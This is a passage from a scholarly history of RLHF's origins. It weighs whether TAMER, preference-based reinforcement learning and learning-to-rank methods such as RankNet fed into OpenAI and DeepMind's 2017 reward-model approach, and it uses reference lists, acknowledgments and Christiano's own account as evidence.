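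- **Ratings.** The survey lists Daniel's 2014 paper here. Ratings can be turned into preferences, because a 7 beats a 5, but preferences can't be turned back into ratings.

The last border excludes the work of Daniel and colleagues from preference-based reinforcement learning, as the specialists themselves define it. Yet that work is one of the four sources the 2017 paper acknowledges, and the one that supplied its method for choosing questions. Wirth and colleagues agree that a rating contains more information than a preference, but say it isn't clear that people can pass on the extra information reliably. OpenAI's language team ran into this problem two years later.

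The 2017 survey treats the 2017 paper as a more scalable form of preference-based reinforcement learning. The journal received the survey in December 2016, six months before the 2017 paper came out, so the discussion of it must have been added in the November 2017 revision. OpenAI and DeepMind's method fit the field's existing definitions, which go back to the 2013 survey.

The survey brings together people from both of the groups that founded the field in 2011. In the slides *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) recounts finishing a doctorate at the French institute Inria in 2014 under Schoenauer and Sebag, Akrour's co-authors on the 2011 paper, and then spending more than six years at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Fürnkranz and Wirth worked there, as did Jan Peters, who supervised Akrour's work and had co-written Daniel's paper on the robot hand. No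 one who wrote the survey co-wrote the 2017 paper, so the evidence linking this field to OpenAI and DeepMind is what Christiano and colleagues chose to acknowledge.

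## Was TAMER an ancestor or a parallel line?

Christiano and colleagues also cite TAMER, a method that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced at the University of Texas at Austin three years before the first papers on preference-based reinforcement learning. A TAMER agent learns to predict a person's approval and acts on its predictions, so it contains an early kind of reward model. The evidence favours calling TAMER a parallel line, though less clearly than its brief mention in the 2017 paper suggests.

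### Learning to predict approval

People had trained programs with reward and punishment before TAMER. Cobot (2001), by Isbell, Stone and colleagues, was a program in the online chat world LambdaMOO. Users rewarded or punished its actions, and it learned from those signals by ordinary reinforcement learning. In 2006, Thomaz and Breazeal had people train a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. The trainers gave more reward than punishment, and sometimes used reward to encourage the robot's next action instead of judging its last one. A standard algorithm credits every reward to past actions, so it credits that kind of encouragement to the wrong ones.

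Both systems fed people's signals straight into reinforcement learning. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, put a model in between. The name stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. From these signals the agent learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$, the approval it expects for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. It then takes the action with the highest prediction:

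$$a = \arg\max_{a}\ \hat H(s,a)$$

Fitting $\hat H$ is supervised learning. If the model predicts 0.2 and the person gives +1, the error is 0.8, and the program adjusts the model to predict more approval for that action and similar ones. If the person gives no feedback, the model doesn't change, because the person may have looked away or be satisfied. The agent doesn't need to try random actions, because a good trainer keeps punishing a bad action until the model predicts more approval for another action, which the agent then tries.

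This works if there is time to react to each action. In faster tasks, several actions may have passed before the person presses a key, and the program has to work out which of them the signal was about. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, solved this by spreading each signal over the recent past. Let $f$ be the probability distribution of a person's delay. A step that began $t_i$ seconds before the signal and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it gets the credit

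$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

In one of their tasks, each step lasted about 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the signal arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The step before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The program averages the descriptions of those steps using these weights, then corrects the model's prediction for that average.

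### Tetris and Mountain Car

Of the nine people who trained agents to play Tetris, five knew artificial intelligence well and four had no background in computer science. The agent chose where each falling piece should land, less than once a second, so the trainer could judge every choice. Its model was a weighted sum of changes in 22 numbers that describe the board, such as column heights and the number of holes. The instructions Knox and Stone read to the trainers without a computing background allowed about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the experiment.

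By the third game, TAMER agents averaged about 66 lines. The quickest comparable program that learned without a trainer had needed 120 games to reach 50. Other programs eventually did far better, and the best averaged 586,103 lines after 3,000 games, though it had learned nothing in the first 500. Most TAMER trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Some of the high-scoring programs used a model of the same form, so Knox and Stone suspect that the limit came from correcting TAMER's model in small steps of fixed size, or that a weighted sum is too simple to describe a person's approval.

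The second task was mountain car, the same hill-climbing problem that Akrour's and Wilson's groups used in 2012. Nineteen people trained agents on it. Knox and Stone compared these agents with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in two versions, one tuned to do well over 3 attempts and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents reached the top sooner than the first version throughout. They beat the second for the first five attempts and then roughly matched it. Agents trained by the best five people consistently beat both versions, while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 attempts. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

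In both tasks the trainers knew the official score and tried to raise it, but the agent never saw the score. The 2017 team tested its method in much the same way. One reason the TAMER agents learned quickly is that the researchers had chosen in advance how to describe the board and the car, so the model had few weights to learn. That was also true of the early preference-based systems.

### Why it looked only one step ahead

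A reinforcement learning agent normally tries to maximise the sum of all its future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value. Knox's project page at the University of Texas at Austin describes TAMER as using a discount factor of 0, so that only the next signal counts.

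A person's approval differs from an ordinary reward. A chess program may receive +1 for a win and nothing for any earlier move, so it has to work out which moves led to the win. Someone watching can recognise a blunder at once, and their disapproval already takes the later consequences into account, so the agent doesn't need to add up future approval. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a coded reward as flawless but poor in information, and human signals as rich in information but flawed, because people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. They tested eight ways of combining the two on mountain car, and the best combinations did better than either alone.

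Giving more weight to future reward also caused trouble. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), traced this to people's habit, which Thomaz and Breazeal had noticed, of giving more reward than punishment. Suppose a trainer teaching a robot to reach a goal gives +1 for each of three moves and −1 for a fourth that takes the robot back to where it started. Each lap of this loop earns +2. If reaching the goal ends the task, it also ends the reward, so a robot that values future reward as much as immediate reward will circle forever. Knox and Stone call such a loop a "positive circuit", and two thirds of their trainers created at least one.

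*Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) removed the trap by making the task endless. The robot moved around a grid of 30 squares, and whenever it reached the goal, it went back to the start and kept collecting approval. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, so a generous trainer does no harm. The trainers were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The robot learned a model of their approval as before, but now used it as the reward for value iteration, an algorithm that calculates the long-term value of every square.

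With a discount factor of 0.99, 19 of 23 trainers got the robot to the goal five times within 300 moves. That was the highest success rate, though not clearly different from the rates at 0, 0.7 and 0.9. Looking further ahead helped when the researchers later changed the conditions without further training. They started successfully trained robots from ten squares off the usual route, and 18 of the 19 trained at 0.99 found the goal from all ten. When they blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 found a way round, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. The robots trained at 0.99 had learned something about where the trainer wanted them to go, as well as which moves to make. Knox and Stone thought this might one day let a robot find better behaviour than its trainer had in mind.

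The method didn't scale well. The program could update every square of a small grid about 40 times per move, but that is impossible in a large task. A version that mostly updated squares near the robot took an average of 272 moves to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for the full version. Approval raised the value of nearby squares while distant ones remained at zero, so the robot tended to stay where it was. Knox and Stone left this problem to future work.

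### When approval depends on the learner

Others continued to use human signals directly as reward. Pilarski and colleagues (2011), for example, trained the controller of a prosthetic arm that way. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) questioned the assumption, shared by TAMER and related methods, that the same action in the same situation deserves the same signal.

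In one experiment, people trained a virtual dog to walk to a target without crossing certain squares, rating each step from −50 to 50. In the last of three rounds, every dog took the same acceptable but roundabout route. The average rating for its first step was +9.8 among people who had earlier seen their dog walk straight across the forbidden squares, −18.3 among those who had already seen it take the roundabout route twice, and −10.8 among those who had seen it take the best route. People therefore rated the same step positively or negatively depending on what the dog had done before.

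COACH interprets a trainer's signal as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour. Suppose three routes are worth 1, 2 and 3. The trainer should give +1 for the middle route if the learner always takes the worst one, and −1 if it always takes the best. COACH adjusts the policy directly from these signals, without a reward model, so it resembles RLHF less than TAMER does.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH and TAMER on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER it learned three and tended to forget earlier training. In one case, the trainer rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball. Later a single reward for staying still made it drive off, because the weaker signal lowered the program's estimate of what staying still was worth. One of the researchers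 did all the training, so the comparison isn't neutral, but the forgetting follows from how TAMER works.

RLHF mostly avoids this difficulty by using comparisons. When a person sees two clips or two responses together, any change in their standards affects both and largely cancels out.

TAMER moved to deep networks in the same year as the 2017 paper. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) had nine people train agents to play the Atari game Bowling from the screen image. The program first learned to compress images from random play into 100 numbers, so human feedback only had to train the small network on top. It also stored every feedback signal and reused it many times. After 15 minutes and roughly 1,000 signals, all nine agents played at least as well as their trainers, and six played better. The original TAMER, trained by five other people, learned nothing useful from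 the same images.

### The case for descent

The 2017 team clearly knew this work. Christiano and colleagues write that TAMER "also learn a reward function", and the works they cite there are Knox's 2012 dissertation and the 2013 paper. In the 2013 paper the learned model serves as the reward for an algorithm that plans ahead, so it has the basic structure of RLHF:

| | TAMER (2008 and 2009) | The 2013 version | The 2017 method |
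|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Approves or disapproves while watching | The same | Compares two recorded clips |
| How the model learns | Predicts the size of the signal | The same | Predicts the choice, with the pairwise logistic loss |
| What the model is for | Choosing the next action | Reward for planning over the whole grid | Reward for deep reinforcement learning |
| Who decides what to judge | The trainer | The trainer | A program |
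| Coded reward | None | None | None |

Knox and Stone had also shown that people with no technical training could teach an agent, which preference-based reinforcement learning had not shown. Christiano and colleagues list teaching by non-experts among their aims. They also describe the TAMER and COACH experiments as using "actual human feedback", which Wilson's experiments had not done. The shaping experiments may have given them confidence that ordinary people's judgments would be good enough.

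### The case against it

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) doesn't describe TAMER as an ancestor. It calls the approach of TAMER and related work "less similar" to its own and credits the basic approach to Akrour and colleagues. That attribution is plausible, because Akrour's systems already had the same central loop and also used comparisons. The 2017 team could have got everything they needed from that work and the other sources they name, without TAMER. MacGlashan and colleagues, by contrast, call TAMER an inspiration for their work, although their method discards the part that most resembles RLHF.

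Another resemblance looks like borrowing, though Christiano and colleagues could easily have come up with the idea themselves. They turned each Atari game into a single endless episode, as Knox and Stone had done with their grid in a paper that the 2017 team cites. The 2017 team had a different reason, which was to avoid giving away the goal, and they credit nobody for the change.

TAMER's short-sightedness separates it less from InstructGPT than from the 2017 paper, because InstructGPT treats a whole response as one action and so looks no further ahead than TAMER did. The two still differ in how they choose an action. A Tetris agent can score every legal placement of a piece and take the best, but no program can score every possible response to a prompt. RLHF therefore needs reinforcement learning to train a separate policy that produces high-scoring responses.

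TAMER could also have influenced the 2017 team indirectly, through the papers by Akrour or Wilson, but a citation of TAMER in those papers wouldn't be enough to establish this. The 2017 team says it took from Wilson a way of asking people to compare short clips, and Akrour's first system fitted its score with a method from learning to rank. TAMER has neither of these features. Akrour also co-wrote the 2017 survey that excludes papers by Knox and Stone on the grounds that they deal with advice to a system that already has a reward. That description fits their 2010 combinations better than TAMER itself, which has no coded reward. Still, the exclusion suggests that Akrour and the other specialists saw this work as related to their field but not as its origin.

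### How Knox and Stone describe the relation

Stone co-wrote *Deep TAMER*, which appeared three months after the 2017 paper and would have been a natural place to claim that the 2017 method descended from TAMER. Warnell and colleagues call the 2017 work "indeed similar to ours" but note that it needs about 10 million steps of experience and a simulator running in the background while the person gives feedback, whereas Deep TAMER needs only a few thousand steps and no simulator at that stage, so it can run on a laptop. They present the two methods as alternatives and don't suggest that either came from the other.

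Knox has since made a stronger claim, writing in the Future of Life Institute's *Brad Knox*, a first-person profile, that the 2012 dissertation "pioneered" the RLHF approach now used to train language models. The University of Texas at Austin's staff profile, also titled *Brad Knox*, credits Knox with pioneering work on RLHF too. The biography for a 2025 talk at Stanford University more cautiously describes the dissertation as early pioneering work on "human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning". The dissertation is a better candidate than the original TAMER papers because it also covers learning with a high discount factor, and the 2017 team cites it. But a pioneer only has to come early, and none of these short biographies offers evidence that OpenAI or DeepMind took the method from Knox.

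The claim also depends on what "RLHF" means. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call learning from pairs of clips "a type of" RLHF, which leaves room for other types, including learning from approval. But in 2008 Knox and Stone wrote that TAMER "should not be seen as a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm", because it only predicts approval and picks the action with the highest predicted approval. If RLHF requires reinforcement learning on a reward that comes from human judgments, the original TAMER doesn't qualify, but the 2013 version does, as does Cobot, which Stone had helped to build seven years before TAMER.

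## Did the reward model come from learning to rank?

The 2017 paper and the 2020 paper on summarising train their reward models with the same basic loss but credit it to different fields. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues credited the statistics of paired comparison, naming Bradley and Terry and the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues credited learning to rank. Although Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both papers, neither reference list includes work from the field the other paper credits.

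Mathematically, it is fair to credit either learning to rank or Bradley and Terry, because the two fields arrived at the same formula. Historically, the case for Bradley and Terry is more convincing. But learning to rank did also reach the 2017 paper through the robotics research that the paper says it followed.

### Scores from paired comparisons

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published an early model of paired comparison in 1927. Thurstone wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as how serious people think a crime is. In the model, each item makes an impression whose strength varies from moment to moment around an average, following a bell curve. People pick whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. In the simplest case, with averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the same spread $s$ for both items,

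$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula that Wilson and colleagues used in 2012 for comparing clips has the same form.

Two years after Thurstone, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, better known for work on set theory, studied how to rate players in chess tournaments where some had played more games than others. Zermelo gave each player a strength $p$, set the chance that player 1 beats player 2 at $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$, and looked for the strengths that made the results most probable. Bradley and Terry published the same model in 1952, apparently without knowing about Zermelo's paper.

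Zermelo's calculation already amounts to minimising the pairwise logistic loss. If each strength is $p = e^r$, a win has probability $\sigma(r_{\text{winner}}-r_{\text{loser}})$. The probability of all the results together is the product of these terms, and minus its logarithm is the sum

$$-\sum_{\text{games}} \log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}}-r_{\text{loser}})$$

The strengths that minimize this sum therefore make the results most probable. The logistic version of the Elo rating system for chess uses the same model on a different scale, where a gap of 1 between two reward model scores corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

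In 1959 Luce extended the model to any number of options. Luce assumed that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. If people choose tea over coffee twice as often as the reverse, they should do so whether or not there is also juice. It follows that the chance of choosing option $i$ is its share of the total strength:

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

None of these models can score a new item. Each item has its own score, which comes from comparisons involving that item, so a chess player has no rating before playing a game. A reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared. Learning to rank provides a way to do this that the 1952 formula lacks.

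### How search engines learned to rank

A search engine has to rank pages for queries that nobody has judged, so it needs a function that scores a page using features such as how many words the page shares with the query. In 1989 Norbert Fuhr fitted functions like this to people's judgments of which documents were relevant. In 1994 Brian Bartell and colleagues learned how to combine the scores of several search systems so that the resulting ranking agreed better with such judgments. Stiennon and colleagues cite both papers.

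They also cite Joachims's *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), which replaced the judgments with clicks. People rarely bother to give a search engine feedback, but every click leaves a record. However, a click shows only that a page looked better than other pages the person had seen, not that it is good. In data from about 1,400 queries, for example, the average position of the links people clicked was almost the same for three ranking methods, between 6.0 and 6.3, even though people judged the methods to be very different in quality.

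Joachims therefore turned clicks into comparisons. Suppose someone clicks on links 1, 3 and 7. If they read from the top, they saw link 2 and skipped it before choosing link 3, so they probably preferred link 3 to link 2. In the same way, they probably preferred link 7 to links 2, 4, 5 and 6. The three clicks give five comparisons but no absolute rating of any page. OpenAI's language team had a similar reason for asking labelers to choose between responses instead of rating them.

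To learn from these comparisons, Joachims used a ranking SVM, a version of the support vector machine, then a leading method for classifying data. The ranking SVM scores each page with a weighted sum of its features. For each comparison, the program tries to make the preferred page score at least 1 more than the other.

Joachims tested the method with a search engine that combined the results of five others. About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used it, and the ranking SVM trained on 260 of their queries. Joachims then mixed the learned ranking with Google's so that users saw almost equally many links from the top of each and couldn't tell which was which. They clicked on more links from the learned ranking on 29 of 88 queries and more from Google's on 13. On the other 46, they clicked equally often on both or not at all. The result was statistically significant,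 but it shows only that the method could adapt to one small group of people with similar interests.

Burges, Shaked and colleagues at Microsoft replaced the weighted sum with a neural network in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (2005). They called their system RankNet. Its main data came from 17,004 queries to a commercial search engine, with up to 1,000 documents per query and 569 features per document. People had rated some of the documents from 1 to 5, and RankNet trained on pairs with different ratings.

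In a test on artificial data, a neural network with random weights set the correct order. A two-layer RankNet put 97.7% of test pairs in that order, compared with 90.1% for a one-layer version, which can only compute a weighted sum. When a random polynomial set the order instead, the second layer made almost no difference (69.3% compared with 69.0%).

RankNet resembles a language reward model more closely than the Bradley–Terry model does, because RankNet and the reward model are both neural networks that give each item a single score and train on pairs. A search engine compares documents only with others for the same query, just as InstructGPT's labelers compared responses only to the same prompt. The loss depends only on gaps between scores for the same prompt, so the comparisons don't determine whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another.

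### RankNet's loss is the reward model's loss

Let $o$ be the score of item 1 minus the score of item 2, and let $\bar P$ be the target, meaning the probability that item 1 should rank higher. Burges and colleagues train RankNet to minimise

$$C = -\bar P\,o + \log(1+e^{o})$$

If item 1 is the better item, the target is 1. Since $-o = \log e^{-o}$, the two terms combine:

$$C = \log e^{-o} + \log(1+e^{o}) = \log(1+e^{-o}) = -\log\sigma(o)$$

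With $o = r_1 - r_2$, this is exactly the pairwise logistic loss in the 2020 paper.

The two methods even treat ties in the same way. For a tie, RankNet's target is one half, which gives $C = \log(1+e^{o}) - o/2$. This is smallest when the scores are equal. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip. Leaving aside their allowance for random answers, the loss is then

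$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(o) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-o) = \log(1+e^{o}) - \tfrac{o}{2}$$

In Burges and colleagues' test, adding tied pairs to the training data hardly changed RankNet's accuracy. It ordered 69.0% of test pairs correctly after training on about 102,000 pairs without ties, and 68.8% after training on those plus about 20,600 tied pairs.

Burges and colleagues cite the 1952 article on the Bradley–Terry model and note that the model's strengths could be exponentials of RankNet's scores, but they reject the model as too restrictive. Their example is a ranking in which A is certain to beat B, and B is certain to beat C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A is certain to beat B only if B's strength is zero, and then B can't be certain to beat C.

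This objection applies equally to RankNet, because the logistic function reaches 1 only if the gap between the scores is infinite. For any finite scores, the two models give the same probabilities. For example, Burges and colleagues derive a rule for combining probabilities, under which A beats C with probability 0.69 if A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.6 each. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same answer, because the odds multiply ($1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$, and $2.25/3.25 \approx 0.69$).

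So a citation had linked the two literatures twelve years before the 2017 paper, but it was there to draw a contrast. Burges and colleagues instead cite a 1988 paper on neural networks by Baum and Wilczek for the logistic function.

### Choosing the best of four

The 2019 paper on GPT-2, in which labelers picked the best of four responses, fits Luce's more general rule. Ziegler and colleagues set the probability of the chosen response at its own $e^{r}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all four. If each strength is $p_i = e^{r_i}$, this is Luce's formula, and the loss is minus its logarithm. (The paper prints the loss without the minus sign. Taken literally, it would train the model to predict the wrong answer.)

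Suppose the four summaries score 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −0.5. Their chances of being chosen are then about 52%, 23%, 16% and 9%. The first summary is about 2.2 times as likely to win as the second, and under Luce's assumption the ratio would be the same if those two were the only options. This assumption can fail. If two of the four summaries are nearly identical, they may split the votes of people who like that kind of summary, and each will look worse than it would in a direct comparison.

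The 2019 paper's reference list contains neither Luce nor RankNet. But the 2017 paper had already named the Luce–Shepard rule as the general form of its loss, so the researchers who worked on both only had to return to that form when they moved from two options to four. This is weak evidence that OpenAI's researchers thought of the loss as a model of human choice, since the same formula is also the standard output of neural networks that classify things into several categories.

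### Where the ranking SVM differs

The ranking SVM also learns a score from pairs, but with a different loss. For each pair, it requires

$$r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}} \ge 1 - \xi, \qquad \xi \ge 0$$

Here $\xi$ is the amount by which the gap falls short of 1. The program keeps the sum of these shortfalls small while also keeping the weights small. Joachims (2006), in *Training Linear SVMs in Linear Time*, shows that the smallest possible shortfall is $\max(0,\, 1-\text{gap})$, known as the hinge loss. The two losses compare as follows:

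| Score of preferred item minus score of the other | Hinge loss (ranking SVM) | Logistic loss (RankNet, reward models) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4 | 3.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 |

Both losses grow roughly in a straight line when the order is badly wrong. They differ mainly when the order is right. Once the gap reaches 1, the hinge loss is zero and the pair has no further influence, while the logistic loss keeps pushing the scores apart, though more and more weakly. The hinge loss also has no built-in interpretation as a probability. A gap of 2 means only that the scores differ by more than the required margin of 1, whereas under the logistic model it means that 88% of people would be expected to prefer the first item.

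Stiennon and colleagues do use the probability. They describe their reward model as predicting the log odds that a summary is the better one, which fits the Bradley–Terry model and RankNet but not the ranking SVM. They don't cite the RankNet paper, and of their five sources on learning to rank, only Tie-Yan Liu's textbook covers RankNet's loss.

The other four citations may reflect less reading than they suggest. Stiennon and colleagues divide them into two papers on explicit feedback, by Fuhr and by Bartell and colleagues, and two on clicks, both led by Joachims. Joachims had already named Fuhr and Bartell in 2002 when discussing earlier methods that needed explicit judgments. Stiennon and colleagues could easily have taken both the names and the distinction from that discussion.

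### The route through robotics

The 2017 paper cites no work on learning to rank, but it does cite people who used it. Akrour and colleagues wrote in 2011 that learning to rank was one of two inspirations for their robot-training method. The other was energy-based learning, which trains a model to give better solutions a lower "energy". They fitted the robot's score with SVMrank, a software library for ranking SVMs, and credited it to Joachims's 2006 paper. Their requirement for each pair of attempts was

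$$\langle w,\mu_{\text{better}}\rangle - \langle w,\mu_{\text{worse}}\rangle \ge 1-\xi$$

where $\mu$ describes an attempt and $w$ holds the learned weights. If $\mu$ instead describes how well a web page matches a query, this is the requirement that Joachims used for search results.

The group's 2012 paper, *APRIL*, again used a ranking SVM and cited the same paper by Joachims. The two fits that the researchers used to choose each new attempt were also ranking SVMs. Christiano and colleagues say they follow the basic approach of *APRIL*, which connects their work to learning to rank through one intermediate paper.

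The ranking SVM came from a slightly different problem, ordinal regression, which predicts grades such as "poor", "fair" and "good". Joachims's 2006 paper takes the requirement on pairs from work by Herbrich and colleagues on that problem. *Efficient algorithms for ranking with SVMs* (Chapelle and Keerthi, 2009) credits the method jointly to Herbrich and colleagues' work of 2000 and Joachims's of 2002. The chain of citations from the 2017 paper therefore runs through *APRIL* and Joachims to Herbrich. Joachims appears in both accounts of the reward model's origin, since Stiennon and colleagues name him as a source and the 2017 team followed people who used his work.

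The other founding paper of preference-based reinforcement learning also uses ranking, but of a kind that doesn't lead to a reward model. Cheng and colleagues used label ranking, which orders a fixed set of labels, here the available actions, for each new case. Their method uses a separate model for each pair of actions, and these models only vote, so there is no single score for reinforcement learning to increase. The method also can't be applied to text, because there are far too many possible responses to have a model for each pair.

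So a general idea passed from search engines to robots and then to the 2017 paper: collect comparisons, fit a score that puts the preferred item higher, and use the score on items that nobody has judged. But Christiano and colleagues replaced the hinge loss with the logistic loss and the weighted sum with a deep network. They could also have encountered the statistics of comparison in the same literature. *APRIL* describes a system that helps users choose the look of a computer image and models their choices with the normal curve, as Thurstone did.

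### How much a shared formula proves

The order of events weakens the 2020 attribution to learning to rank. The OpenAI team already had a pairwise reward model in 2017 and a version for language in 2019, so it can't have meant in 2020 that it had just found the approach in that field. The team may have been pointing readers to a field that had solved the same problem earlier, or belatedly acknowledging something that Christiano or Amodei had known in 2017. The papers don't show which, but only the second would make learning to rank a direct source of the loss.

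The identical mathematics doesn't show whether the reward model came from learning to rank either, but it does mean that results about one method hold for the other. For instance, Burges and colleagues prove that if you put items in any order and fix the probability for each neighbouring pair, those probabilities determine all the others. So when a labeler ranks nine InstructGPT responses, eight probabilities determine all 36. This holds for both RankNet and a reward model, so neither can represent people who usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

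The matching formula is weak evidence that the reward model came from learning to rank, because the formula is easy to derive independently. Zermelo derived it first, and Bradley and Terry later did so separately. Anyone who knows logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, can get it by applying that method to the difference between two scores. InstructGPT and the 2020 paper list the same nine works in the same order, which is much stronger evidence of copying because the order is arbitrary.

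In his experiments, Joachims also added 50 artificial comparisons for every page a user clicked on, each ranking that page above a random other page. This was partly to keep the learned ranking close to the original ones. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar purpose, but OpenAI's researchers took it from Jaques's work on melodies and chatbots, so the similarity alone doesn't show that one method came from the other.

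The best evidence that learning to rank contributed to the reward model is that Akrour and colleagues used SVMrank in 2011, because they name both the software and the paper behind it. RankNet is much closer to a modern reward model, but nothing in the 2017 paper connects the two.

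## What do reference lists leave out, and how far can they be trusted?

The 2017 paper lists 45 works, and none of them is an essay by its first author, Paul Christiano, who had been writing online about training AI systems on human judgments since at least 2015. A search that follows only reference lists will miss those essays, along with conversations, comments on drafts, and techniques so familiar that nobody cites them. Studies that compare citations with other evidence of influence suggest that a citation is a fairly good sign of a connection between two works, but that a missing citation is weak evidence that there was none.

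### Essays outside the reference list

Two ideas from Christiano's early essays come close to the later method. One is the approval-directed agent, which takes whichever action it expects a human overseer to rate most highly after thinking about it at length. The other is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system observes its reward in only a small fraction of its attempts. Combined, they describe a system that learns from a few human ratings what a person would approve of and then acts on its predictions, which is roughly what Christiano and colleagues built in 2017.

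TAMER also picks the action with the highest predicted approval, though it predicts the reaction of someone pressing a key in real time. This similarity alone doesn't show that Christiano got the idea from Knox and Stone.

We can probably learn more from the essays about the purpose of the 2017 project than about its parts, because the paper cites other sources for its comparisons, its loss and its way of choosing questions. The paper does cite three works on the same concerns as the essays, all for the worry that an AI system's objectives may not match human values. They are Bostrom's *Superintelligence*; "Should we fear supersmart robots?", a short magazine article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell; and "Concrete problems in AI safety" (2016), which Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote with four others.

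"Concrete problems" also discusses semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a way to supervise a system when human attention is scarce. So one of the ideas from the essays is only one citation back from the 2017 paper, but the 2017 paper cites "Concrete problems" in a sentence about something else. That citation is classed as a mention, so the tracing rule would drop it.

### Who read the drafts

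Nine people read drafts of the 2017 paper, according to its acknowledgments, and three of them had co-written works that it cites. Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot co-wrote "Score-based inverse reinforcement learning" (2016), on learning a reward from scores for whole attempts at a task. Owain Evans co-wrote a 2016 workshop paper about systems that incur a penalty each time they observe a reward. One of his co-authors was Jan Leike, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper. Christiano and colleagues cite the workshop paper and Akrour's *APRIL* where they leave a better way of choosing questions to future work.

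So the team had expert advice on learning rewards from human judgments. The acknowledgments don't show what the advice changed. People usually read a draft after most of the experiments are finished, when their comments can still change the wording and references but not much of the method. The paper on scores appears only in the bare list of ten works that opens the related work discussion, and it may be there because two of its authors read the draft.

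None of the nine readers thanked in the 2017 paper co-wrote the papers it cites by Akrour, Wilson, Daniel or Knox. The acknowledgments therefore give no sign of personal contact with the researchers whose methods were closest to its own.

They do thank the contractors who compared the clips, four of them by name. The contractors' judgments shaped the behaviour of most of the trained systems, but the contractors don't appear in a citation network.

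### Christiano's account of the project

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) writes that before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical. They therefore took little interest in its deeper problems, such as what happens when people can't tell whether an action is good. Christiano wanted to get a basic version working so that researchers could move on to those problems.

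This helps explain why the 2017 paper discusses cost in such detail, including the price of 5,000 comparisons at the minimum wage. If the main objection was that human feedback is too expensive, a method that needed thousands of hours of human time would not have overcome it, even if the method worked.

Christiano's first thought was to use only synthetic feedback, with a program answering the questions. Amodei, then Christiano's manager at OpenAI, argued that using real people from the start would be more compelling. This decision was important because most earlier experiments with preferences had used simulated judges. The reference list doesn't show Amodei's part in it.

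The account also covers the period between 2017 and the first language-model paper in 2019. Christiano had planned to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018. In mid-2017, Alec Radford helped him build a prototype with LSTMs, an older type of neural network for processing text, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time, convinced that language models were the most important place to try the method, and started a larger team in 2018. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, which produced the 2020 paper. Ryan Lowe eventually led the effort that became InstructGPT, which used the results in OpenAI's products.

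This strengthens the already close connection between the 2017 paper and the language-model papers, because the move to language was under way in 2017. The author lists are consistent with this account, since Radford and Irving co-wrote the 2019 paper and Lowe co-wrote the 2020 and 2022 papers.

There are reasons for caution about the rest. Christiano was writing more than five years after the events, in reply to critics who thought RLHF had done harm by making AI more useful and speeding up its development. That gave Christiano a motive to play down the method's commercial importance, and the post does argue that others would increasingly have been likely to develop it anyway. Christiano had less motive to misremember who built which prototype. The account's main limitation for tracing the method is that it names none of the earlier researchers, such as Akrour and Wilson, and doesn't mention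 TAMER or learning to rank. It therefore can't show when the team read this earlier work or what they took from it.

### A citation network beside a written history

In *The Use of Citation Data in Writing the History of Science*, Garfield, Sher and Torpie (1964) examined how often citations agree with a historian, using the history of genetics. They picked out 40 discoveries, made between 1820 and 1962, from *The Genetic Code*, a popular book by the biochemist and novelist Isaac Asimov. They then found the 65 papers that had reported those discoveries.

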